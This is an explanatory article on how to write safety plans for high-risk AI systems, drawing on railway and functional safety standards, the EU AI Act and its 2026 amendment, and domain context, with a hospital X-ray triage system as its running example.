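# Safety plans for high-risk AI systems: what they must contain and how the domain of use shapes them

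## What a safety plan is and which AI systems count as high-risk

A safety plan is a document that sets out the schedule, tasks, responsibilities, criteria and resources for a project's safety work. Engineers write one when a fault in what they are building, such as railway signals, a car's brakes or a shutdown valve on an oil platform, could injure or kill someone. Anyone on the project can check the plan to see who will look for dangers, who will test the safeguards, when the work is due, and what results are good enough.

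AI developers have begun to adopt the practice because AI now reads medical scans, helps steer vehicles and ranks job applicants. A high-risk AI system is generally one whose failure or misuse could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The phrase also has a legal meaning in the European Union, whose AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to systems that meet a particular test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since changed part of that test.

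Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads chest X-rays and moves suspected collapsed lungs to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every image, and the system changes only the order. Under the Act, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer.

### Two definitions and a gap

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a safety plan as a plan "to manage and guide the execution of the safety activities" of a project, including dates, milestones, tasks, deliverables, responsibilities and resources. EN 50126, the European railway standard, defines it as a documented set of scheduled activities, resources and events that an organisation uses to ensure that an item meets the safety requirements of its contract or project. *The Agile Safety Plan* (Myklebust,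 Stålhane and Lyngby, 2016) presents both definitions together.

The railway definition is more demanding than the ISO one, which a project could meet with a tidy schedule. Under EN 50126, the schedule is meant to get the safety requirements met, so a plan is inadequate if the team finishes every task on time but leaves a requirement unmet.

Both wordings come from older editions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) replaced the 2011 text for cars. The railway committee revised EN 50126 in 2017, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) based an international standard on it, *Railway applications* (2025). That standard has an example outline of a safety plan in an annex and a new, separate clause on safety cases.

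The car and railway standards derive from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly, as when a sensor has to close a valve. Myklebust and colleagues found neither the term "safety plan" nor the concept in IEC 61508. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry body, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

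The new edition will probably leave the gap open. Its list of main changes covers AI, staff competence and the independence of those who check the work, but not a safety plan, and the groups of new terms in the IEC's companion draft of definitions (2025) do not include one either. The IEC's 2025 draft under the same title contains most of the planning, but spreads it across a clause on managing functional safety and separate clauses on planning for operation, validation and installation. Committees for particular industries have combined these parts themselves. For example, the machinery standard IEC 62061 gained a "functional safety plan" in the edition from the IEC (2021).

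Some regulators examine the plan itself. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, requires applicants to have a safety management expert review the plan for completeness and plausibility, and to submit a record of the review with it. Teams often start the plan too late for such scrutiny to help. Myklebust and colleagues attribute this to a belief that teams must know the whole project before planning its safety. They recommend starting early and filling in the plan as information arrives.

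### The plan and the documents around it

People outside the field easily confuse the safety plan with four other documents, partly because all five discuss the same dangers. The sentences below are invented and all concern the hospital's X-ray system.

| Document | Its job | A sentence from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Schedule the safety work and assign it | "Before the hospital switches the system on, the clinical safety lead tests it on X-rays from the portable machines, and an independent assessor checks the results." |
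| Risk assessment | Work out what could go wrong, how badly and how often | "If the system overlooks a collapsed lung, the patient may wait too long for treatment; this could be fatal, and we expect it to happen rarely." |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system is safe enough for a given use | "The system is safe enough to order this hospital's queue, because it met its criteria on this hospital's own X-rays and a radiologist reads every image." |
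| Quality management system | Fix how the company works on all its products | "We release a new version of the X-ray system, like any other product, only after a second engineer has signed the test report." |
| Emergency plan | Direct people when something has gone wrong | "If the system stops during a shift, the radiographer on duty phones the radiologist and the department returns to its manual queue." |

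Readers are most likely to confuse the safety plan with the safety case. The plan commits people to future work, while the safety case argues for a claim about a finished system. The IEC draft describes a safety case as "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence" that the system meets the standard's requirements in the environment where people will operate it. Under EN 50126, the safety plan should include a process for preparing safety cases, along with the project's risk assessment and its criteria for tolerable risk. If a provider follows its plan faithfully and the tests come out badly, the safety case can fail even though the plan has worked as it should.

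The AI Act requires risk management in Article 9, a quality management system in Article 17 and monitoring after release in Article 72, but it does not require a document called a safety plan. A safety plan is a natural place to assign owners and dates to those duties.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. In the hospital, one hazard is an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung but sits unflagged in the ordinary queue. The harm is what the patient suffers if treatment comes too late. The hazard can pass without harm if the radiologist happens to open that image next or a nurse notices that the patient is struggling to breathe. Safety engineers look for hazards because a hospital that counted only injuries would not discover the problem until a patient was hurt.

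ISO 26262 addresses hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction, but an AI system can create a hazard even when every component works. A trained model can miss a collapsed lung, for example, perhaps because its developers had few X-rays from portable machines to train it on.

Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. The X-ray system also produces false alarms, which push other patients back in the queue. A typical false alarm causes a short wait and a typical miss could be fatal, but false alarms may be far more common. Determining which is the larger risk requires estimating the likelihood and severity of harm from each.

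For a missed collapsed lung, the likelihood of harm per X-ray breaks down into three factors:

P(harm) = P(collapsed lung) × P(miss, given a collapsed lung) × P(harm, given a miss)

The provider directly controls only the middle factor. How many patients arrive with collapsed lungs depends on the hospital, and how often a miss leads to harm depends on how long unflagged images wait. A missed image drops back one place each time the system moves a later image ahead of it, so that patient can wait longer than if the hospital had never bought the system. The wait can be longer still if staff have come to rely on the system and, for example, leave unflagged images until the end of the shift.

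Engineers state the likelihood of failure per demand for a safeguard that rarely has to act, and per hour for one that acts often or all the time. The best rate anyone may claim for a single electronic safety system under the IEC draft is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours. These figures need care when applied to AI, because a model can have failures built into its design, such as a blind spot for portable X-rays. The drafters acknowledge that engineers cannot in general put a probability on such systematic failures. The draft therefore applies on its own to one class of AI software, and to another only in combination with a further technical specification.

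Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If the hospital sets a maximum wait for unflagged images, a patient the system missed waits less, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### The AI Act's two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use it serves.

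The product route, in Article 6(1) of the Act, covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The product must also be of a kind that requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. Since the 2026 amendment, an assessment required solely for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference that endangers nobody, does not count. High-risk status does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to bring in an outside body. Where the product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards (the officially recognised European ones) instead, they keep that option, provided they also apply such standards to the AI requirements.

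The X-ray system would normally take this route. Software that sorts patients' images by suspected disease is generally a medical device in its own right, and the medical device regulation is among the laws in Annex I. The system therefore does not also have to be a safety component of another product.

An AI system can also count as high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses where AI can seriously damage people's lives, often without physical injury: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. A provider that concludes its system is exempt must document that assessment before release, register the system in an EU database, and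 show the assessment to national authorities on request.

A system can fall under both routes. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, and an X-ray queue in an emergency department could arguably count as triage. For such systems, the amendment directs the provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product law, which here is the one for medical devices.

### What makes a component a safety component

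Whether AI built into a larger product counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2026 amendment kept both alternatives from the 2024 text and added a meaning for "safety function": a component has one if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Under recital 7, part of the amendment's explanatory preamble, the provider determines that purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

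EU legislators gave their reason in the same recital. Providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems were safety components, and the high-risk category could have grown to cover more systems than the risks justified. For example, some software decides on which floor an empty lift should wait. If it fails, people wait longer, but a cautious lawyer might still have treated it as high-risk because lifts come under a safety law. The recital now makes clear that being part of a regulated product does not by itself give a system a safety function.

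Braking is a harder case. The European Trade Union Confederation, writing in Social Europe, describes a forklift truck whose AI detects imminent collisions and applies the emergency brake. In its example, a worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise them as a person, and the driver brakes manually with only metres to spare.

If the manufacturer states that the system is meant to prevent collisions with people, that is enough to make it a safety component. If the manual instead describes driver assistance that provides smoother stops and reduces tyre wear, the stated purpose is unrelated to safety, and the exclusion in Article 6(1a) may apply. But Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, as a brake that slams on without cause under a raised load surely would.

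A brake that fails to engage when it should is a more debatable case. The manufacturer can argue that this failure only leaves the driver to do the braking, as every forklift driver did before AI. But a driver who has come to rely on the automatic brake may watch the aisle less closely and end up worse off than with no system, much as patients do when radiologists rely on the flag. Article 6(1b) does not specify whether to compare the failed system with a working one or with none. Comparing it with a working system seems closer to the purpose of a safety law, but regulators and courts will have to decide.

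The Confederation's warning is that "any further" narrowing of the definition could leave critical systems such as this brake outside the high-risk category. Aimed at a future amendment, the warning is sound. Against the present text it has less force, because the failure test applies whatever the manual states. It does have some purchase on recital 7, which excludes assistance and convenience functions without repeating the failure test. A provider who read only the recital would come away with a narrower definition than the articles contain, and the provider, who names the purpose, also bears the cost of compliance. Recitals help courts to interpret EU law, but they cannot override its articles. (The forklift raises a separate problem, since the same amendment took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable requirements.)

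### When the requirements apply

As of December 2026, no provider has to meet the high-risk requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in regulated products. The 2028 date applies to the X-ray system if it counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

Legislators postponed them mainly because the supporting standards and the national authorities were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements, so without standards each company has to work out for itself what compliance means. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August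 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

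## What the plan has to contain

Most of the EU's AI standards are unfinished, so a provider that wants to plan its safety work now has to take the plan's outline from an older industry. The 1999 edition of the railway standard EN 50126 lists sixteen items that a safety plan has to cover. It draws on IEEE 1228, a software standard from 1994. Myklebust and colleagues reprinted the list with comments in 2016. The list doesn't mention AI, but most of it would suit the hospital's X-ray system with little change.

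### Policy, scope and system description

The list begins with the policy and strategy for achieving safety (item a) and the scope of the plan (item b). A policy is a course the organisation has formally agreed to, and a strategy is the detailed way of carrying it out. The hospital's policy might be that no patient with a collapsed lung should wait longer than under the old manual queue. Its strategy might combine local testing with a maximum wait for unflagged images. The scope states which wards, X-ray machines and patients the plan covers. If the team leaves it vague, a ward may start sending children's X-rays to a system that the provider tested only on adults, and nobody will be responsible for catching the mistake.

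Conventional projects keep the scope steady through formal change control, often by tying the scope to the contract. In agile projects, developers build software in short rounds and revise their aims as they go, so they expect the scope to change several times. Myklebust and colleagues note that safety requirements are often far more stable than other requirements.

Item c is a description of the system, usually in a separate document that the plan refers to. *Quality and Safety Plan*, a template from an engineering handbook, calls for the boundary of the safety-related system, including the signals that go in and come out. A boundary in the wrong place hides hazards. If the provider draws it around the trained model alone, nobody is responsible for the network link that carries the flag to the radiologist's screen. A flag that never arrives delays the patient's care just as a missed diagnosis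 would, and no test of the model will reveal the failure.

### People, tasks and deliverables

Item d covers roles, responsibilities and competence. Part of item f requires the people who check the work to be independent of those who did it, to a degree that suits the risk. Under the handbook template, the plan lists responsibilities by name, and each person named must appear in the company's competency register. If a plan gives only job titles, a test assigned to "the clinical safety lead" will not happen while that post is vacant.

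The life cycle (item e) is the sequence of stages from first concept to retirement. The plan has to set out the safety tasks in each stage and how they depend on one another. Otherwise, a team can complete every task but in the wrong order. The X-ray provider might train its final model before doing the hazard analysis that identifies portable machines as a danger, and would then need new images and a new model.

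The plan also has to list the safety deliverables (g), the links to other plans (m), and the constraints and assumptions behind the plan (n). Even experienced engineers often leave out some of this information. Two of the 2016 paper's authors had worked on several railway projects and found that plans often omitted the software assessment report, which the standards require. Assumptions tend to appear in several places in the safety case, so an engineer who corrects one copy may miss another.

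### Hazards, criteria and tests

Item f is the longest on the list, with ten parts. The first few cover how the team will identify and analyse hazards, manage risk as the project goes on, decide what risk is tolerable, and review whether the safety requirements are adequate. Teams usually take over hazard logs from the manufacturer and the buyer, then add a new analysis of their own. The standard design of the European Train Control System, which supervises train speeds, has a single core hazard, which is that a train exceeds the safe speed or distance given to the system. An equivalent for the X-ray queue might be that a patient with a collapsed lung waits longer than is safe.

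Failure mode and effects analysis is a common method for working out how each component could fail and what would follow. Myklebust and colleagues recommend starting such analysis early, using generic and industry-specific information, because architectural decisions are expensive to reverse.

The plan must also state the criteria for tolerable risk before test results come in. Regulation sets these criteria for railways, but in other domains the project may have to justify its own. A team without criteria will decide what is good enough after seeing its results, when the release date is close and there is pressure to accept them.

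The remaining parts of item f cover system design, verification, validation, assessment and audit. Verification checks the output of each stage against its specification, while validation checks that the finished system does its job for its users. The X-ray model could pass verification by reaching its specified accuracy on the provider's archive, then fail validation in a hospital where half the images come from machines not represented in that archive. An assessment compares the system with its requirements. An audit checks whether the team followed the plan, so audits alone may not show whether the product is safe.

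### Approval, changes and life in service

Items h and i are the processes for preparing safety cases and for getting the system approved. The plan should state who approves the system, on what evidence and when. Otherwise the assessor may not see the evidence until the end of the project, when gaps are most expensive to fill.

Under item j, the plan needs a further process for approving modifications, and the team has to show that a change has not harmed the unmodified rest of the system. This requirement is the hardest to meet for AI. When a programmer corrects one module of conventional software, the other modules stay the same, and an engineer can trace which of them depend on it. Retraining a neural network, however, can change its response to any image. The model may have no unmodified part, so the provider has to repeat all the tests, whereas a railway engineer might repeat only a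 few.

Once the system is in service, someone has to analyse its operation and maintenance to check that it is as safe as the requirements demand (item k). A hospital that skips this knows only how the system performed before release. Someone also has to maintain the safety documents (item l), including the hazard log, a running register of each hazard, its safeguards and its status. Without a log, a hazard that one engineer spotted during design can be forgotten when that engineer leaves.

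Item o covers suppliers. The plan must specify what a subcontractor has to deliver and who checks it. Otherwise the project inherits faults that it has no right to investigate. Article 25(4) of the European Union's AI Act contains a matching duty, which the 2026 amendment keeps. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI models, tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The duty does not apply to parties who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. An X-ray provider that builds on an open-source image-processing library therefore has to schedule its own tests of that library.

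The last item, p, requires periodic audits, assessments and reviews throughout the life cycle. EN 50129, the companion standard for railway signalling, grades some of these by safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be. It recommends audits of tasks at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends them at levels 3 and 4. At every level it highly recommends reviewing the safety plan after each life-cycle phase; without review, the plan soon stops matching the project.

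Myklebust and colleagues add one item of their own, a process for preparing the safety manual. The manual contains the information people need to use a component safely in a larger system.

### What AI adds to the list

*The AI Act and The Agile Safety Plan* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Vatn, 2025) extends the railway approach to AI in 19 chapters. The resulting plan is meant to serve as the foundation for later safety cases. Many chapters, such as those on hazards, requirements, documentation and subcontractors, have direct precursors in EN 50126. The book concentrates on process industry, cars, railways and ships, so a hospital or an employer would have to adapt it. Its additions to the standard are still useful because they cover features of AI that the standard's drafters had no reason to consider in 1999.

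A trained model's behaviour depends on its examples, so the plan has to assign people to collect them, label them and keep test data separate from training data. If X-rays of the same patient end up in both sets, the model can score well partly by recognising that patient. Some data tasks also need an end date. Under the amended AI Act, a provider may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find out whether its model serves some groups worse than others, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

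The plan needs to describe the AI component separately, including the type of model, its version and its sources of uncertainty. In the book's chapter *Compliance with Regulations, AI, and Functional Safety Standards* (2025), Myklebust, Stålhane and Vatn point to a recommended practice from DNV, a certification company, that covers two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness that more data will not remove, as when a patient moves and blurs the image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the developers had few portable X-rays. The difference affects the schedule because a provider can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting more images, while a blurred image calls for a safeguard such as a repeat X-ray.

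The book pairs the system definition with its operating conditions, which transport engineers call the operational design domain. For the X-ray system, these might include the patients' ages, the types of machine and the minimum image quality. The plan also needs a way to detect images that fall outside these conditions, because a model generally returns an answer for any image it receives, including an X-ray of a knee.

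A chapter on human aspects covers the people who are supposed to step in. Johnsen and Park observe that in a critical situation it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. Relying on the operator to take over is therefore a weak safeguard wherever danger develops faster than that, as it does on a road. Myklebust, Stålhane and Vatn, citing a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found a general lack of standards that specifically address human oversight.

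The level of autonomy, meaning how much the system decides without a person, is a separate matter. The X-ray system only reorders a queue, so a miss delays a doctor's review of the image. If the hospital later let the system dismiss apparently normal images unread, a miss could mean that no doctor ever saw the image. Most of the hazard analysis would then be out of date, even if the model were identical. A good plan therefore records the level of autonomy and treats any increase as a modification that needs approval under item j.

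Tools and pre-existing software complete the additions. IEC 61508 sorts software development tools into three categories by the damage that an error in them could do:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the executable code.
- T2 tools, such as test generators, can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can become part of the product.

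According to Myklebust and colleagues, tools in the second and third categories need a certificate or other assurance, and a team that cannot get it may have to reconsider the tool and the project's safety plan. AI development relies heavily on tools in the third category. The software that trains a model and an AI assistant that writes the product's code both shape the product directly. A pretrained model from another company is even harder to assess, because the provider may not know what data went into it.

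### Where the AI sits: the usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

How much of this work a project needs depends on how the AI relates to the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes four usage levels. The invented examples below concern a chemical plant with an automatic shutdown valve.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
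| A | Inside the safety-related system | A model decides when to close the valve |
| B | Used only while engineers develop that system | A model helps to write the valve's control software |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A model raises output and brings the pressure closer to its limit, so the valve has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate network forecasts orders for spare parts |

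Levels A and B each have two sublevels, depending on whether the AI allows automated decision-making. A model that decides when to close the valve is at A1. One that only diagnoses a worn sensor, while conventional logic controls the valve, is at A2.

Level C is the easiest to overlook, since the AI has no safety role and its developers may never meet the safety team. The X-ray queue is a similar case, because the radiologist's reading is the safeguard and the AI changes when that reading happens. Level D needs scrutiny because it relieves the project of most of the work, so the plan should require evidence that the AI is separate.

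These levels do not correspond to the AI Act's categories, which depend on the product and its intended purpose. A coding assistant at level B will normally fall outside the high-risk rules because it never becomes part of the product. Its mistakes can still end up in the valve, so the safety plan has to cover the assistant whether or not the Act does.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gap. No such methods are known for Class III. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

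### The same contents in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act overlaps with much of the railway list. Article 9 describes a continuous process for managing risk. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, evaluates them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, adds risks that emerge after release, and adopts measures against them. Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system. Article 72 covers monitoring after release, and Annex IV sets out the technical documentation the provider must show to authorities.

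| EN 50126 items | Article 9 | Article 17(1) | Article 72 | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and scope (a, b) | Intended purpose as the starting point | Strategy for compliance (a) | – | Intended purpose (1) |
| System description (c) | – | Technical specifications (e) | – | General description, architecture and data (1, 2) |
| Roles and competence (d, f) | Knowledge and training expected of deployers | Resources and accountability (l, m) | – | Names on signed test reports (2) |
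| Life cycle, tasks and deliverables (e, g, m, n) | Process runs through the whole life cycle | Design, development and quality control (b, c) | – | Development methods and steps (2) |
| Hazards and risk criteria (f) | Identify and evaluate risks; judge residual risk | Risk management system (g) | – | Description of risk management (5) |
| Verification and validation (f) | Tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Tests before, during and after development (d) | – | Test procedures, metrics and reports (2, 4) |
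| Safety case and approval (h, i) | – | Conformity assessment procedures (a) | – | Standards applied; declaration of conformity (7, 8) |
| Changes (j) | Regular review and updating | Management of modifications (a) | – | Planned and actual changes (2, 6) |
| Operation and maintenance (k) | Evaluate risks found through monitoring | Monitoring and incident reports (h, i) | Collect and analyse performance data | Monitoring plan (9) |
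| Hazard log (l) | Documented risk management | Record-keeping (k) | Document the data collected | Description of risk management (5) |
| Suppliers (o) | – | Security of supply (l) | – | Third-party tools and pretrained systems (2) |
| Audits and reviews (f, p) | Regular systematic review | Quality assurance (c) | – | – |

The match is weakest in the rows on approval and audits. None of the four texts calls for a safety case, and Articles 9 and 17 do not require the people who check the work to be independent of its developers. Outside scrutiny depends on how a system reaches the market. Because the X-ray system is a medical device, an outside body would normally examine its provider's quality system, whereas providers of most systems under Annex III assess themselves. A provider that based its safety plan on the Act alone could leave out independent assessment and still comply with the law.

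The Act, however, covers risks to fundamental rights, which the railway list does not. An engineer who worked only from EN 50126 would look for ways the X-ray queue could injure patients, but might never check whether it made some groups wait longer.

The 2026 amendment lets smaller firms present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create and outside assessors must accept. Every provider may scale its quality system to its size, but must keep the rigour needed for compliance. By 2 August 2027 the Commission also has to specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that some duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply twice. The Commission could include medical devices, so the X-ray provider should expect its duties to change.

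### One harmonised standard, and the missing ones

The quality management standard, EN 18286, supports Article 17. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision gave it harmonised status on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It applies to providers in any sector.

The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), can support much of the safety plan. Its clauses cover responsibilities, competence, verification and validation, data management, the supply chain, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release, serious incidents and management reviews. An annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights. Under the draft, a company that already has a quality system for its industry does not need a second one. For example, a medical device maker can add the AI requirements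 to its ISO 13485 system.

EN 18286 is a quality management standard, so it requires a company to have a procedure for testing but leaves the technical content of the tests to other documents. The X-ray provider could follow it in full and still have no harmonised method for measuring how often its model misses a collapsed lung. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect with the claim "This standard changes everything."

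Providers are still waiting for those other documents, which cover risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The standards committee is working in ten areas, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The 2026 amendment also calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with product laws, and work on those depends partly on the unfinished standards.

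The delay has drawn attention to how the standards are drafted. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Providers that cannot follow the drafting have little to base their plans on until the final text is available.

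In the meantime, companies can use international standards as substitutes. For Article 9, Myklebust, Stålhane and Vatn suggest, among others, IEC 61508, the general risk standard ISO 31000, the AI risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. None of these gives a legal presumption of compliance, and Myklebust and colleagues consider current safety and AI standards insufficient to make the Act's requirements concrete. They found only three documents that combine functional safety with AI, including TR 5469. A safety plan written today should therefore list the standards it relies on and assign someone to review that list as new standards appear.

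### High-impact AI in South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk requirements. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. Under Article 34, a business that offers such AI, or a product or service using it, must draw up and operate a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, provide human oversight, and keep documents on its safety measures. Of the requirements in these laws, the risk management plan is the closest in name to a safety plan, but the Act itself has no list of contents comparable to the sixteen items in EN 50126.

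In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies but not private companies. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, ensure human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

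Under the memorandum, the impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who did not develop the system, and an official must accept the risk. These requirements are closer to the railway tradition than to the EU's Articles 9 and 17, which do not address them. If a federal veterans' hospital bought the X-ray system, these duties would probably fall on the department that runs the hospital, whereas most of the EU's duties fall on the provider.

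### How much to settle at the start

Engineers disagree about when this full plan should be complete. EN 50126 places it in the second phase of the life cycle, when the project has a concept and is defining the system but has designed almost nothing. The argument for finishing it this early is that a plan can restrain a project only if it exists before the project is well under way. Managers then know what the safety work will cost, and the assessor can object before anyone builds the wrong system.

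Myklebust and colleagues favour a plan in layers. A high-level plan lists, for managers and assessors, the main tasks, the deliverables and the reviews at which managers can stop the project. Developers then plan the details in each sprint, a fixed period that usually lasts one to four weeks. Towards the end of a sprint, they can review the safety requirements in the meeting where they prepare the next round of work. Before making a change, they analyse its effects and add any new hazards to the hazard log.

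The main argument for this approach is that a team required to complete the plan at the start will either put it off or invent the details. Another argument is cost. The 2016 paper cites cases in which documents consumed up to half of all project resources, and an earlier study by some of its authors found that companies could reuse more than half of the documents needed for certification under IEC 61508. These figures support handling documents better, but they do not show that agile plans make systems safer or projects cheaper. The paper does not compare projects that used the two approaches, and its authors helped to develop the agile method it recommends.

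The objection is that fast development cycles work against precaution. Teams get credit for what they can demonstrate at the end of a sprint, and a week spent looking for hazards may produce nothing to show. Frequent changes also create more chances to break a safeguard, and if the plan is always open to revision, the team can change it to suit the results. The IET, a British engineering institution, adds that agile methods may bring less benefit if developers cannot quickly show software to users and learn from their reactions. Developers often cannot do this with a safeguard that acts once in several years.

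Defenders of the agile plan reply that the parts that protect people stay fixed. In the scheme of Myklebust and colleagues, the team does much of the risk work and defines the architecture before the first sprint. Reviews follow a strategy set in advance, and only the details below that level change.

This answer is a good one for conventional software, whose safety requirements tend to be stable. It is weaker for AI, because some of the most serious hazards, such as a model's blind spots, appear only after training. But this is at least as much a problem for the complete plan, since a hazard analysis closed in phase two would miss the same blind spots and leave no scheduled occasion to add them.

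Article 9 of the AI Act offers a more specific remedy for revising the plan to suit the results. It makes risk management a continuous, iterative process, but it also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. The hospital's safety lead could reasonably leave the test dates and the list of portable machines open for months. But the plan should set the highest acceptable rate of missed collapsed lungs before anyone runs the model on the hospital's images, and any later change to that rate should need the independent assessor's agreement.

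## Why the plan depends on where the system is used

The safety lead has to know how the hospital works before choosing the highest acceptable rate of missed collapsed lungs. Suppose the hospital takes 60,000 chest X-rays a year and 600 of them show a collapsed lung. The system detects 95% of those, or 570, and moves them to the front of the queue. The other 30 keep their normal place in the queue.

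Thirty misses a year might be tolerable if a radiologist reads every image within the hour. With the same model, they would be much more dangerous if unflagged images waited overnight. The difference is the domain context, the setting in which people use the system.

### The parts of a domain context

For a safety plan, the context has six parts:

- The intended purpose is the use that the provider states for the system. Here it is to order a queue for a radiologist who reads every image.
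- The operating conditions are the limits within which the system should work as designed, such as X-rays of adults who mostly stand in front of a fixed machine.
- The people exposed are all those the system could harm. They include patients with other illnesses, whom false alarms push back in the queue.
- The users' skill is what the people who act on the output know and can do. A radiologist may spot a collapsed lung that the system missed, while a nurse may have no training in reading X-rays.
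- The surrounding equipment and safeguards include the scanners, the network, any maximum wait for unflagged images, and the staff who watch patients on the wards.
- The sector rules are the laws, standards and professional duties of the field, which for the hospital include medical device law.

Under NIST's risk framework, organisations document a system's intended purposes, its types of users, the settings where it may be used, and the laws and norms that apply there. Article 9 of the AI Act, in the amended wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer and "the presumable context in which the system is intended to be ...". "Presumable" implies that the provider is partly guessing. The engineers behind a hospital system, for example, may never have seen the wards where it will be used, and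 Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, has found that some developers in the offshore industry lack domain knowledge.

The other safeguards at a site are often what varies most from place to place, though neither passage mentions them. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that oil companies define safety barriers separately for each installation. They object that current risk methods tend to examine AI models in isolation from the routines around them.

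### Writing it down: the concept of operations

Engineers record the context in a concept of operations, an early document on how people will use the system. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), it describes who the controllers are, what actions they may take and what feedback they should receive. For the X-ray queue, it might state that the system may reorder images but never remove one, that only a radiologist may close a case, and that the safety lead receives a weekly list of collapsed lungs the system did not flag.

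Aviation engineers write the concept of operations before they set the operating conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, follows that order. In its concept of operations, the system gives pilots last-resort advice, both vertical and horizontal, to prevent a collision. The paper then defines the operational domain and the operational design domain, aviation's terms for the operating conditions of the whole system and of its AI component. The words "last resort" imply that the usual means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, so the tests have to include aircraft that are dangerously close.

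The order matters because a team that starts from what its model can handle tends to end up describing the model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, finds that most audits of algorithms make this mistake, examining general properties without defining where the system will operate. She considers risk assessment intractable for models with no single domain unless that is defined, because there are too many possible uses to examine.

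### The argument for context

The case for building a plan around its domain rests on three premises:

1. A hazard belongs to a system in use, so nobody can identify it from the model alone.
2. The severity of harm and the number of people exposed vary with the setting.
3. The domain sets how much risk is acceptable.

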